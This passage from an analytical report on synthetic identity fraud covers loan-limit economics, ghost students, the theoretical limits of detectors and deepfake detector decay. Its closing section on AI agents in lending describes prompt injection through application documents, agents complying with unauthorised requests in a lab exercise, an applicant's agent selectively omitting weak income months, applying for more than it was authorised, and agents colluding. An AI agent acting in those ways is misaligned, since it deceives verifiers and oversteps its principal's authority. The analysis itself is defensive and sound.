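| $500 | $8,000 | −$100 | $2,950 |

If the lender offers $2,000 immediately, a fraudster with a fabricated identity makes $1,400 by disappearing with it. Cutting the first loan to $500 makes that unprofitable. Repaying the first loan and disappearing with the second is also unprofitable in this example, as long as the second loan is below $2,100. If the lender instead offers $8,000 after one good year, the fraudster can profit by waiting.

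If the lender discovered half of the remaining fabricated borrowers every year, it could safely lend Ruth Keller $5,000 in the third year, but not the $8,000 she asked for until the fourth. Even this timetable is optimistic, because the fabricated borrowers still undetected after the first year are probably the hardest to recognise.

Some loans can't start small. Car buyers, for example, usually need the full loan at once. That may be one reason why US car lenders' exposure to synthetic identities grew while exposure in some other kinds of lending was flat or fell. TransUnion put the car loan exposure at $1.8 billion in the first half of 2023, up 38% in a year.

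### What the low limit costs honest newcomers

Suppose every newcomer wants $2,000 and gets $500. A genuine newcomer borrows the other $1,500 elsewhere at 30% interest instead of 10%, which costs an extra $300 over the year. The lender gives up a 5% profit on the same $1,500, or $75.

If 1% of 1,000 newcomers are fabricated, the low limit costs the 990 genuine ones $297,000 in extra interest and the lender about $74,000 in profit. It prevents only $20,000 in losses to the ten fabricated borrowers, so the lender loses money overall. The lender breaks even when about 3.6% of newcomers are fabricated. The lender and its honest customers together break even at about 16%.

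The relevant base rate is the share of applicants who would be fabricated if the lender had no limit. A lender that offers $2,000 to anyone who passes its checks will attract more fabricated applicants once fraudsters learn of the offer. If low limits work, the lender will see few such applicants and might wrongly conclude that it no longer needs the limits. This mistake is easy to make because any base rate is hard to measure.

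A lender can reduce the drawbacks of a low starting limit by using it only for applicants whose identity is still in doubt. Someone who proves their identity with a passport chip and a matching Social Security record could receive the full amount at once. The low limit would then apply mainly to people with few records.

### Cheap pseudonyms

Economists studied the same problem in early online communities. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick asked how people can trust one another when anyone can abandon a bad reputation and return under a new name.

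In their model, players meet at random in each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the history attached to a name. When nobody can change names, players can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round.

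When new names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and enjoy the trust that others give to newcomers. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single act of cheating, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. A more robust solution is for established players to sometimes cheat newcomers, who accept it, so that a new name is worth less than an old one with a good history.

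Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. If new players replace a tenth of the group in each round, the group can achieve at most about 95% of full cooperation. The average loss is small, but it falls on new entrants, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

Lending differs from this game because a false identity costs something to make, a lender can investigate, and a borrower who defaults may go to prison. A lender therefore can't use the proof to set a loan limit. But the proof gives a reason to doubt that a cleverer repayment schedule would spare honest newcomers as long as new identities are cheap.

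A low first limit is also wasteful. Friedman and Resnick note that starting newcomers on low stakes is less efficient than having them pay established players directly. The $1,500 that Ruth can't borrow benefits nobody, whereas an entry fee would at least go to someone. But a fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat may exclude a poor newcomer. A refundable deposit has a similar problem. The Federal Reserve also lists the use of secured credit, which requires collateral such as a deposit, as a common characteristic of synthetic identities, but honest people with no credit history use it to build one too.

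Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community, much like the personhood credentials in the previous section. In their model, this identifier restores full cooperation, and players distrust anyone who declines to use one. A legal identity is supposed to serve the same purpose in lending, but it can't if applicants can invent new identities that pass the checks.

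### Students who do not exist

US student aid also makes payment depend on what the student does. The federal government awards more than $120 billion a year in grants, work-study funds and loans to about 13 million students. It pays the college, which deducts tuition and fees and refunds any remainder to the student for living costs. To receive the full refund, a student must stay enrolled for 60% of the term, which often means completing some coursework.

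FinCEN (2026) described how fraudsters get around this in an alert to banks on 24 July, written in consultation with the FBI and the Education Department's inspector general. They concentrate on colleges with open admissions and online courses. The alert covers three kinds of scheme, two of which depend on willing people:

| Scheme | Whose identity | Who does the coursework | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
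| "Ghost students" | A victim's, or a mixture of stolen and invented details | Paid accomplices, or possibly chatbots | May produce documents and coursework |
| "Straw students" | A willing person's own | Often the organiser | None described |
| Corrupt college staff | Usually willing people's own | Sometimes the staff, who may also alter records | None described |

FinCEN says only that fraudsters "may" use chatbots to complete coursework, citing an Associated Press story from June 2025. The FBI's information about paid accomplices is more definite. The alert supports the claim that AI can help fake students stay enrolled, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

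The two court cases it describes in detail both involved straw students. A woman in North Carolina enrolled about 80 of them at community colleges between 2016 and 2023 and faked their attendance and coursework. The scheme won more than $5 million in aid, of which the government paid out more than $3.5 million. A judge sentenced her to five years in prison. In the other case, a university financial adviser and his accomplices recruited more than 60 people between about 2006 and 2021 and offered to help with their coursework for a fee. Many of the students received degrees without doing the necessary work. The adviser received a four-year sentence and had to repay at least $5.6 million.

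Like other willing front people, these students would have passed any identity check. Both schemes ran for years before capable chatbots were widely available. The organisers could already profit despite the cost of doing somebody else's coursework, so AI would reduce a cost that had not deterred them.

Ghost students do more harm to outsiders. Victims may discover that they owe student loans they never took out, or that they no longer qualify for aid. Some real students have struggled to enroll because ghost students had taken so many places. Paying the refund later or in smaller amounts would not solve that problem, because a ghost student takes up a place from the first day.

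The Education Department said it prevented $1 billion in student-aid fraud in 2025, a little under 1% of annual aid. The figure is the department's own and depends on an assumption about what the blocked applicants would have received. It may also include honest students who gave up when the department asked for more proof. It does not measure how much fraud succeeded or how much money was lost.

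### When good conduct is cheap to imitate

Repaying a first loan, like staying enrolled as a student, is evidence that someone is genuine only to the extent that fabricated applicants are less likely to do it. Suppose 1% of borrowers are fabricated, and 95% of genuine borrowers repay a first loan but only 30% of fabricated ones do. Repayment then lowers the probability that a borrower is fabricated from 1% to about 0.3%. If every fabricated borrower repays in order to get a larger loan, repayment instead raises that probability very slightly, to 1.05%. A lender that increased limits after repayment would then be relying on evidence that doesn't help it identify genuine borrowers.

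Generative AI can make this worse because, as the Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* warns, it can produce continuing transactions that closely resemble a real customer's spending. Like FinCEN's warning about chatbots, this one is plausible but thinly supported. The article names no case in which it has happened.

In the two-period example, suppose AI cuts the cost of looking like an ordinary customer for a year from $400 to $50. A fabricated borrower who waits for the $2,000 loan then gains $300 on average instead of losing $50. To make fabrication unprofitable again, the lender would have to cut the second loan below $1,400, and honest newcomers would wait even longer to borrow a useful amount.

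AI can cheaply replace labour, such as writing essays, answering messages or planning plausible purchases, but it doesn't make interest or a deposit any cheaper. Honest newcomers also have to pay interest and deposits, so raising them would exclude people with little money. A better option for the lender is to detect more false borrowers before it raises their limits. If it detected 70% of them instead of 50%, it could raise the second loan back to $2,000 even with the cheaper imitation.

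### Signs that appear after acceptance

Generated identities are harder to detect once the applicant has become a customer, according to the Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 6*. Comparing accounts is more promising than monitoring each one alone, because the same people often run many fake accounts.

The Federal Reserve's *Identifying Existing Synthetics Post-Loss* suggests searching for linked accounts using details that customers changed after opening them, and checking whether one outside bank account pays the bills of several borrowers with different names. These links come from how people run the accounts, so they can remain useful even when every document and selfie looks genuine.

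Links are weak evidence on their own, because families share homes, computers and bank accounts. The lender in the earlier audit example had accepted 95,000 applicants, of whom about 380 were false. If half of the false customers and 5% of the genuine ones share a device with another customer, a search for shared devices would flag 190 false customers and about 4,730 genuine ones. Only about 4% of those flagged would be false, so closing all their accounts would be a serious mistake.

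The lender could instead wait until a flagged customer asks for a higher limit and then require a step-up check. The check would come before the lender put more money at risk, and customers who never asked for more credit would not have to take it. Automatic limit increases would bypass the check, so the lender should exclude flagged accounts from them.

A warning sign of fraud can lose its value, as student aid shows. FinCEN tells banks to look for accounts that receive refunds in several unrelated students' names, but law enforcement has found that more sophisticated groups use a separate account for each refund. A bank that searched only for multiple refunds would miss these groups, and it might see fewer alerts while fraud rose. FinCEN therefore adds other signs, such as several new accounts controlled from one device, or an account that receives a refund and shows no other activity.

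A default, especially its timing, can be evidence of fraud. Never making a payment fits the faster pattern of fraud, and using the whole credit line soon after an increase fits the slower one. Either borrower could be an honest person who has lost a job, but the lender should quickly check whether the borrower has other accounts. The Federal Reserve notes that an identity that defaults on one account is likely to default on its others at around the same time, so if the credit-card team doesn't tell the car-loan team about a default, the lender may lose money on both loans.

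The same Federal Reserve paper describes a credit union's machine-learning tool that flagged about 85% of applications from synthetic identities in early tests. The paper gives no false alarm rate, and the credit union could count only the synthetic applicants it knew about.

### Fraud that the accounts record as bad debt

The Federal Reserve says a lender that has written off a loan as bad debt may never correct the record, even after learning that the borrower was synthetic. The uncorrected record can lead the lender to spend money on the wrong remedy.

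Suppose a lender writes off $10 million a year and synthetic borrowers cause 20% of this, as in Coalesce's estimate. A new identity check would cost $400,000 a year and prevent half of those losses, or $1 million. But if the lender recorded all $10 million as bad debt, its managers will see no fraud in the accounts for the check to prevent and will probably refuse to buy it. They may raise the minimum credit score instead, which would turn away honest newcomers with short credit histories but still accept synthetic borrowers who had spent two years building good scores.

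A model that learns from the uncorrected records may also keep recommending higher credit limits for synthetic borrowers who make small purchases and regular payments.

The Federal Reserve recommends reviewing every credit loss for signs of a synthetic identity where possible. A lender with too many losses to review can investigate a random sample. If one default in 20 involves a synthetic identity, as Coalesce's figures imply, a sample of 200 defaults should contain about ten, compared with fewer than one in a sample of 200 accepted applicants from the earlier audit. The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* suggests that AI tools could help investigators search old credit losses for synthetic identities.

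Reviewing defaults misses false borrowers who are still repaying small loans while they wait for larger ones, so the lender also needs the random audits of accepted customers. Together, the two samples would let it estimate how many false borrowers it discovers before their limits rise, which determines how large the next loan can safely be.

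## Keeping checks current as generation and detection improve

A lender that changes nothing can discover fewer false borrowers this year than last, because the people who make false identities change their methods. In April 2025, Barr compared this contest to a game of cat and mouse, but argued that fraudsters have an advantage. They can try many approaches on many targets, lose little from each failure, and need only a few successes. A bank is slower because it has to review and test a new defence before using it, and it can lose a lot from a single failure.

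Suppose a fraudster finds a method that gets past a lender's check nine times in ten, and uses it to apply for two $500 loans a day. The lender loses $900 a day until it fixes the check. If it spends 30 days testing the fix, it loses $27,000. If it spends a week, it loses $6,300.

But a hurried fix can cost more than the fraud it prevents. If the fix wrongly refused an extra 5% of genuine applicants during the 23 days saved, a lender with 99,000 genuine applicants a year would turn away about 312 more of them. At a profit of $200 each, the lender would lose about $62,000, three times the $20,700 of fraud prevented. If ten fraudsters were using the method, the faster fix would prevent $207,000 of fraud and would be worth the risk.

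### When an attempt stops paying

On average, a fraudster loses money on an attempt if:

s × V < c + k × P

Here s is the probability that an attempt succeeds, V is the amount a successful attempt brings in, and c is the cost of an attempt. k is the probability that an attempt leads to punishment, and P is the amount the fraudster would pay to avoid that punishment.

In the earlier loan example, a fraudster spent $600 to get one fabricated identity accepted, so a first loan of $500 was unprofitable. That $600 could cover ten attempts at $60 each, with one success. Each attempt then brings in $50 on average and costs $60, so it loses money even if nobody is punished. If fakes improve and one attempt in five succeeds, the average gain rises to $100, for an average profit of $40 per attempt.

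Barr recommends raising the cost of attacks and lowering the cost of defence. Most of the measures he proposes act mainly on one term:

| Term and current value | Measure | Value at which attempts stop paying |
|---|---|---:|
| s = 20% | Better checks at banks, faster sharing of fraud data | Below 12% |
| V = $500 | Stronger anti-money-laundering laws and freezing of illicit funds | Below $300 |
| c = $60 | Action against upstream organisations that profit from the crime | Above $100 |
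| k × P = $0 | International police work, consistent laws, higher penalties | Above $40 |

Each row assumes the other terms stay the same, but smaller changes to several terms can have the same effect. For example, attempts also stop being profitable if s falls to 16%, V falls to $400 and c rises to $65. Sharing fraud data can raise c as well as lower s, because an identity that one bank has exposed is less useful at the next.

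For k × P to reach $40, one attempt in 1,000 would have to lead to a punishment the fraudster would pay $40,000 to avoid. Higher penalties have no effect if k is zero, as it may be for someone in a country that does not cooperate with foreign police.

### Two models of adaptation

Computer scientists were studying this kind of contest well before deepfakes. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models it as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. The spammer knows how the filter works and makes the cheapest changes that will get a message through, unless they cost more than the message is worth. The filter's designer expects these changes and calculates the probability that an innocent-looking message is disguised spam.

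In one test with 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a filter designed to account for the added words missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the other missed 164.

The model predicts that a defender who anticipates the attacker's response will do much better than one who ignores it, but it doesn't predict that the defender will win permanently. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding test, the filter's results alternated between two levels. Words that made spam look innocent stopped working once the filter had seen them in a lot of spam, then started working again after spammers dropped them. A lender therefore has a reason to keep testing its verifier against old attacks, such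 as printed photographs, even when nobody seems to use them.

The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows the filter exactly, and that nobody has corrupted the filter's training data. A lender can't rely on any of these assumptions. Its old files probably record some synthetic borrowers as good customers, and it can't list the changes that next year's generators will make in the way that Dalvi and colleagues could list words. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic, but show that an attacker can learn enough about some simple classifiers to defeat them.

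*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies applicants who respond to a published rule. In its example, a school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Every family would pay up to the price of 50 books for a place. If the school asks for 100 books, families with more than 50 will buy the rest. If it asks for 150, only families that already have more than 100 will find it worthwhile to reach that number.

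This model predicts that a public rule can still work if the organisation sets the requirement high enough to allow for gaming, but deserving families then have to buy books they don't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds that making a rule harder to game also widens the gap between the burdens on disadvantaged and advantaged groups. A lender that demands more evidence from everyone may have the same effect, because some honest people find that evidence much harder to supply than others do.

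The school's solution works because the school knows what books cost. If books were free, every family could meet any requirement, and the school could learn nothing from the number of books. Generative AI is moving pictures of licences and faces closer to this situation by making them cheaper to produce. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the model's main assumption about costs "strong and somewhat unrealistic", and Hardt and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, even finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable.

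*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops the assumption that costs are known, and has the organisation adjust its rule over many rounds as it sees how people respond. But a lender may never find out that it accepted a synthetic borrower, so it gets much less feedback.

Both models give reason to doubt that secrecy is reliable protection. Hardt and colleagues warn that details of a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often infer them from its decisions. They accept that some checks may still need secrecy to work well. Secrecy probably protects a lender for a while, but evidence that is hard to fake and easy for an honest person to provide, such as a passport chip, protects it for longer.

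### The limit on any detector

The data a lender examines limits how well any detector can do, however well the lender maintains its software. The limit is the total variation distance between genuine and fabricated applications. This is the largest difference, for any feature or combination of features, between the share of fabricated applications that have it and the share of genuine ones that do. The distance is 0 if the two groups look identical and 1 if they never overlap.

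Being flagged by a particular detector is itself a feature of an application, so the difference between the two groups can't be larger for this feature than the distance:

share of fakes caught − share of genuine applicants flagged ≤ total variation distance

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) states this limit for text, but the argument holds for any kind of data. At a distance of 0.1, a detector that catches 15% of fabricated applicants must also flag at least 5% of genuine ones. Among 1,000 fabricated and 99,000 genuine applicants, it would flag 150 of the fabricated and at least 4,950 of the genuine. At most 2.9% of those flagged would be fabricated, which is below the 3.8% threshold from the earlier examples, so the flag alone would not justify refusing anyone.

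A detector can still be useful at that distance. If one fake in ten has a glaring fault that never appears in a genuine picture, the detector can catch those fakes without flagging any honest applicant.

A lender can also use test results and the inequality to estimate the distance. In the Homeland Security tests, Incode's system caught 86.2% of false documents and refused 0.6% of genuine ones, so the distance between those two sets of documents was at least about 0.86. A check can meet NIST's limit of 10% for both error rates only if the distance is at least 0.8. So the false documents in those tests were still quite different from genuine ones, though the best AI-made documents may be closer.

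Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the limit on detection is less discouraging when a detector has more samples. Suppose a faint sign appears in 55% of generated pictures and 45% of genuine ones, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.1. With one picture per person, a detector can do little better than guess. If it has 101 independent pictures of each person and flags everyone who has the sign in more than half of them, it will catch 84% of fakes and wrongly flag 16% of genuine people. With 401 pictures, it will catch 98% and wrongly flag 2%. Halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of pictures needed for the same accuracy.

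Having more independent samples makes detection easier, which helps a social network with hundreds of posts from one account more than a lender with one application. The frames of a video aren't independent, because they share a camera, a room and possibly a generator. *Limits of Deepfake Detection* (2019) treats the pixels of a picture as independent samples to simplify the problem. This assumption doesn't hold for real pictures, and it makes detection look much easier because a picture may have a million pixels.

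A lender can do more by adding a different kind of evidence. If a generated licence looks perfect but the Social Security number on it belongs to a child, the distance between the pictures may be 0 while the distance between the complete applications is close to 1. Adding evidence can never reduce the distance, because a detector can ignore the new evidence. But it may not increase the distance either. For example, adding Social Security records doesn't increase it when a thief uses Ruth Keller's true details.

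Differences among genuine people also make detection difficult. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) considers universities that test a single essay for AI writing without knowing how the student normally writes. If some students write much as AI does, any detector that catches most AI essays will wrongly flag many of theirs, however good the software is.

The same can happen with selfies. Suppose 5% of a lender's genuine applicants have phones that process pictures heavily, so the distance between their selfies and generated ones is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of fakes must then flag at least 75% of this group. If it flagged no other genuine applicants, its overall false rejection rate would be 3.75%, which might look acceptable to a lender that had not compared refusal rates across types of phone. Garland recommends collecting richer evidence than one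 submission.

### Can detection keep pace?

Some researchers expect detectors to keep up with new generators as long as developers keep retraining them. Others expect fakes to become indistinguishable from real pictures, which would mean signed credentials have to replace judgements about appearance. A third view is that attackers' costs and the risk of punishment matter more than either technology.

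Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, provide good evidence for retraining in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*. They trained a fairly simple detector on webcam videos and deepfakes made from them. It caught 98.7% of fakes from the same collection, but only 64.2% of fakes from a collection made with techniques from about six months later. A detector trained on the newer collection caught 99.2% of the fakes in that collection. The new fakes were still easy to distinguish from genuine videos, but the old detector had not learned the right signs to look for.

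Retraining a detector requires examples of the new fakes, and Richings and colleagues got the best results only with videos of about 100 or more people. Their newer detector also wrongly flagged 24% of the genuine videos in the older collection, so an update that catches new fakes can turn away more honest people. The researchers acknowledge that retraining works only while fakes contain traces that software can learn. If fakes stop containing them, they expect the only remedy to be watermarks and other ways of tracking where media came from.

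*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues that detection depends on fresh data and coverage of many generators as well as better model designs. Its authors developed a system that pays people to contribute new fakes, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the Turing Institute's results support it.

Evidence that detection is falling behind often comes from tests of older detectors. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detectors published between 2018 and 2023 on videos from newer generators. The best detector had an average AUC of 72.5%, while human viewers had an AUC of 93.1%. The human result seems to contradict the DF26 study, in which volunteers recognised only about half of the generated videos. However, the DF26 videos came from more recent generators, and Hasan and colleagues averaged the ratings of roughly 17 people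 for each clip, which cancels out many individual mistakes. A lender's reviewer usually works alone, without the benefit of that averaging.

In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) ran more than 600 simulations in which they updated small detectors on datasets in order of release. The best methods still detected older fakes fairly well, but no method did much better than guessing on datasets released later. The researchers suggest that every generator leaves a unique signature, so nobody can prepare for the next one. However, two of their six datasets contain pictures of everyday scenes and objects, so the subject matter changed as well as the generator. The TwinD detector's AUC of 95.8% on generators absent from its training data is good evidence that different generators leave some of the same traces.

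Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that a generator's release date had no effect on the reliability of a detector's probabilities after controlling for how well the detector could recognise that generator's fakes. A detector may therefore work on a new generator that resembles an old one but fail on an old generator that is unfamiliar.

The US government's two rounds of tests can't show whether commercial products are catching up with attacks or falling behind, because the products and attacks may have differed between rounds. To measure progress, testers would need to keep a set of attacks from each round and try both sets on the old and new versions of the same products.

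The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (January 2026) expected more realistic face swaps and a growing threat from injection attacks over the next 12 to 15 months. It judged that the tools it reviewed had limited ability to get past advanced checks, but that this could soon change. It also said that better defensive AI and tighter controls on AI tools, among other developments, could make the forecast wrong. It gave no numerical predictions, so its accuracy will be hard to judge.

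On this evidence, detection is still viable, but a detector can become much weaker within months if nobody updates it. Credentials are a sensible long-term answer for people who have them, though few Americans do so far. The economic argument for enforcement is sound, but Barr doesn't measure how much fraud enforcement deters, and an individual lender has little control over it. Most lenders will therefore depend on detectors for some years and need a way to notice when theirs stop working.

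### Testing before fraudsters do

The World Economic Forum recommends regular "red team" exercises, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's defences. The vendor should agree to the test in advance, since its systems may hold other customers' data, and people whose faces appear in the test should consent. The test is safest on an isolated copy of the verifier. Testers who use the live system should stop before the credit bureau inquiry, which could create a file for an invented applicant.

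The best interval between tests depends on how much a failure would cost. The lender described earlier has 1,000 fabricated applicants a year, and its document check misses 13.8% of them, at a loss of $5,000 each. If the check began to miss 50%, the lender would lose an extra $151,000 a month. If the failure is equally likely to begin at any time, annual tests would find it after six months on average, at a cost of about $905,000. Quarterly tests would find it after about six weeks on average, at a cost of about $226,000. If each test costs $50,000, the three extra tests a year are worth buying if the chance of such a failure in a given year is above about 22%.

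*Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) recommends training detectors on older generators and testing them on newer ones, in order of release, because detectors in use will encounter them in that order. A lender should ask its vendor for results from this kind of test. The lender's own test set should also include old attacks, in case they return, and pictures from recent genuine customers, in case an update has made the detector start rejecting them.

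Small tests can easily mislead. If a check accepts 16 of 200 attacks, up from 10 in the previous test, the increase could be due to chance. A rise from 50 to 80 in 1,000 attacks would be strong evidence that the check had become weaker, if the attacks were reasonably independent.

### Signs of decay between tests

A document check that starts missing more false documents refuses fewer applicants, which a lender can mistake for good news. At a base rate of 1%, the check in the example refuses 1,456 of every 100,000 applicants. If it began to miss half of the false documents, refusals would fall to 1,094, and the lender might conclude that there were fewer attackers or that the software was wrongly refusing fewer honest applicants. An unexplained fall in refusals is therefore a reason to bring the next test forward.

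The lender can also count the false customers it discovers within six months of accepting them, and compare applicants from January with those from July. Both groups need the same six-month limit because staff have had longer to find false customers among older accounts.

Biswas found a warning sign of poor detector performance that doesn't require knowing which pictures are fake. Detectors gave more scores in the uncertain middle range to pictures from generators they handled badly. A measure of this uncertainty identified the generators for which one detector's probabilities were badly wrong, with an AUC of 99%. But the study grouped the pictures by generator, while a lender's fakes arrive mixed with about 99 times as many genuine pictures. The signal would be easier to see if the lender calculated it separately for each phone model or advertising partner.

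If the detector's probabilities have become unreliable, the lender should correct them before comparing them with its acceptance threshold. Biswas corrected them even for very weak detectors, using labelled examples from the new generator. This makes the probabilities reliable, but the detector gets no better at telling real pictures from fakes.

### Reporting what got through

When a lender discovers a false customer, it should record which checks the person passed, which version of the software was running and how staff found out. The World Economic Forum recommends labelling these cases in a standard way and regularly reporting confirmed results to the vendor. Otherwise, the vendor may mistake accepted fakes for genuine customers when it trains its next version.

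US banks must file suspicious activity reports, and Barr points to a federal rule, adopted in 2021, that also requires them to notify regulators of certain computer-security incidents. The rule mainly covers serious disruption to a bank's systems or services, so accepting a single impostor would not normally trigger it.

Barr also wants banks to share intelligence about fraud in real time. The fraudster who costs one lender $900 a day can move to another as soon as the first has fixed its check, and a warning helps the second lender only if it arrives before the fraudster's applications.

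## When AI agents act for the lender, the applicant or both

Some lenders now give part of this work to AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to plan its own steps and operate tools such as database lookups with little supervision. A lender's agent might open Ruth Keller's file, compare her licence with a credit bureau's records, ask her for another document and recommend a decision. Ruth may also have her own agent fill in the application.

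### What agents already do in lending

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a system they deployed for a US consumer credit product. One agent coordinates several others, which check the identity document, fetch credit bureau data and decide whether the applicant needs a step-up check. It then recommends accepting the applicant, refusing them or referring them to a person. Previously, staff and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day, and each case typically took two to three days. The agents finish about four in five cases on the same day, and people review the rest within a week, so some of these applicants may wait longer than before.

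Of every 900 people who try to apply, the system turns away about 100 because they don't have both a working phone number and a working email address. It settles 640 of the other applications on the same day and refers 160, so the same-day share is 80% of the applications it processes but 71% of everyone who tried. Guda and colleagues report speed and audit results but no false acceptance rate, so their account shows that agents can do this work quickly, but not how well they recognise a generated identity.

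Goldman Sachs has also used Anthropic's Claude model to develop agents for client onboarding. According to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, the agents review documents, extract names and decide whether to ask for more evidence, under human oversight.

It is harder to tell how common such systems are. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial firms surveyed were at least piloting agents, including 23% that had gone beyond a pilot. Separately, 52% were using or piloting some kind of AI for KYC and money-laundering checks, and 54% for credit decisions. If the same firms answered the questions about agents and KYC, as few as 4% could have had both agents and AI in KYC, and even those might have used the agents for something else. The European Central Bank (ECB) reports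 that more than 85% of the large banks it supervises use AI "in some form", which is even less specific. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption, partly because there is no clear definition.

### Has an agent deceived a verifier?

The Dutch and Hong Kong cases, FinCEN's alerts and the reports of AI agents working in banks contain no example of an autonomous agent deceiving a verifier, whether another agent or ordinary software. The culprits they identify are people, some of whom used generative tools.

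This is weak evidence that it has never happened. A lender sees the application but not who or what prepared it, and few lenders publish their failures. There is some laboratory evidence that agents can be misled. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites an exercise lasting several weeks in which researchers attacked AI agents and recorded them complying with unauthorised requests. But those agents were not checking identities for a bank.

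Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, rejects the idea that agents are easier to fool than people. He told American Banker that criminals usually get into a company by tricking its staff, and that a person's instincts weaken towards the end of a shift. The volunteers' results in the DF26 study support him, but a flaw in a model may cause the same mistake on every file, not just the few that a tired reviewer would get wrong.

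Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which ordinary image software is not. A language model receives instructions and evidence in the same form, so it may follow instructions inside a document it was only supposed to examine. Guda and colleagues reduced this risk by never giving the model the raw documents. Other software first removes personal details and extracts the few fields the decision requires. Unusual cases that depend on anything else in the document go to a person, because the model can't settle them.

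They don't claim to have eliminated the risk, because a misleading value could still arrive in one of the permitted fields. An audit that compares each decision with the lender's policy would catch such a value only if it led to a decision the policy didn't support, so it would miss a value that led to a wrong decision consistent with the policy.

### When a genuine customer sends an agent

A lender might reasonably be suspicious of an application that a program has filled in. That makes sense only while genuine customers rarely use programs to apply. Suppose that 20% of fabricated applications show signs of automation and the base rate is 1%:

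| Genuine applications that show signs of automation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fabrication if automated |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 40 | 29% |
| 10% | 2 | 2% |
| 20% | 1 | 1% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

In the first row, automation is a good reason for a further check. By the second, it no longer puts an applicant above the 3.8% threshold from the earlier examples, and by the last it is slight evidence that the applicant is genuine. A lender that kept its old rule would refuse customers for using a common product. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, expected the first consumer-facing agents to arrive in earnest in early 2026, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

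The lender then needs to know who authorised the agent, what they authorised it to do and who answers for its mistakes. Suppose Ruth tells her agent to find a loan of up to $5,000 and it applies for $8,000. She never agreed to this loan, but checks on her identity would not reveal that, because she exists, her licence is genuine and the agent is hers.

### "Know your agent"

*SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that buy and pay for things, notes that KYC rules assume the account holder is human. It proposes that whoever deploys an agent should pass a KYC check that links their legal identity to the agent's digital identifier. The company that runs the infrastructure would monitor transactions for money laundering, and the law would treat the agent as an automated process, not a customer.

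*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls for a similar framework under the name "Know Your Agent". A firm would establish who operates an agent and which legal person stands behind it, which software it runs, what it may spend, what records it keeps and how somebody can withdraw its authority. The firm would keep checking, because an agent can change its software or tools. These are sensible questions, but the answers would leave a lender with gaps:

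| Question | Proposed evidence | What the lender still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind the agent? | The deployer's legal identity | Whether the deployer's own KYC check was sound |
| Which software is it? | The declared model and version | Whether that software is the one running |
| What may it do? | Permissions and spending limits | Whether Ruth understood and wanted this loan |
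| What did it do? | Logs | Why it did so, and whether what it submitted was true |
| Can someone stop it? | A way to withdraw authority | Whether a withdrawal will arrive before the payout |

The first gap is the most serious for this subject. If someone can pass a remote KYC check as Laura Finch, they can deploy an agent with valid credentials in her name. And if the deployer is a company with a million users, its identity doesn't show which user is applying.

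A lender can avoid much of the difficulty by dividing the work between the agent and the applicant. The agent could fill in the form and collect the documents, while Ruth scans her passport chip, takes the selfie and confirms the amount on a screen the agent doesn't control. This takes her a few minutes and gives the lender direct evidence that she wants the loan. Some customers use an agent because they can't manage those steps themselves, so the lender would still need another route for them.

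*Agent-to-Agent Finance* leaves legal accountability with the principal, the person or firm for whom the agent acts. This makes it easier to establish who owes the money than who lied. If Ruth's agent enters an income of $90,000 when she earns $60,000, the application is false, but Ruth may not have known.

### When both sides use agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven conditions that make failures more likely, including unequal information, problems of commitment and trust, and weak security between agents. The list includes no probabilities, but it shows that lenders face risks other than forged documents.

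Ruth's agent knows far more about her finances than the lender's agent. If the maker of Ruth's agent earns a fee for each approved loan, the agent may have been trained in a way that leads it to send only her three best months of income. Every document would be genuine, so a forgery detector would not catch the omission. The lender would have to choose the months itself or get the figures from her bank. An agent's promise that Ruth will repay, or its assurance that she has approved the terms, also deserves little weight unless someone stands to lose something if it is false.

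The two agents can collude without a secret agreement. If the lender rewards its agent for completed loans, both agents do better when neither raises a doubt. Miscoordination may be more common than collusion. For example, an applicant's agent might misread a request for a second document and miss the deadline, causing the lender to refuse a genuine customer.

### Five lenders with one check

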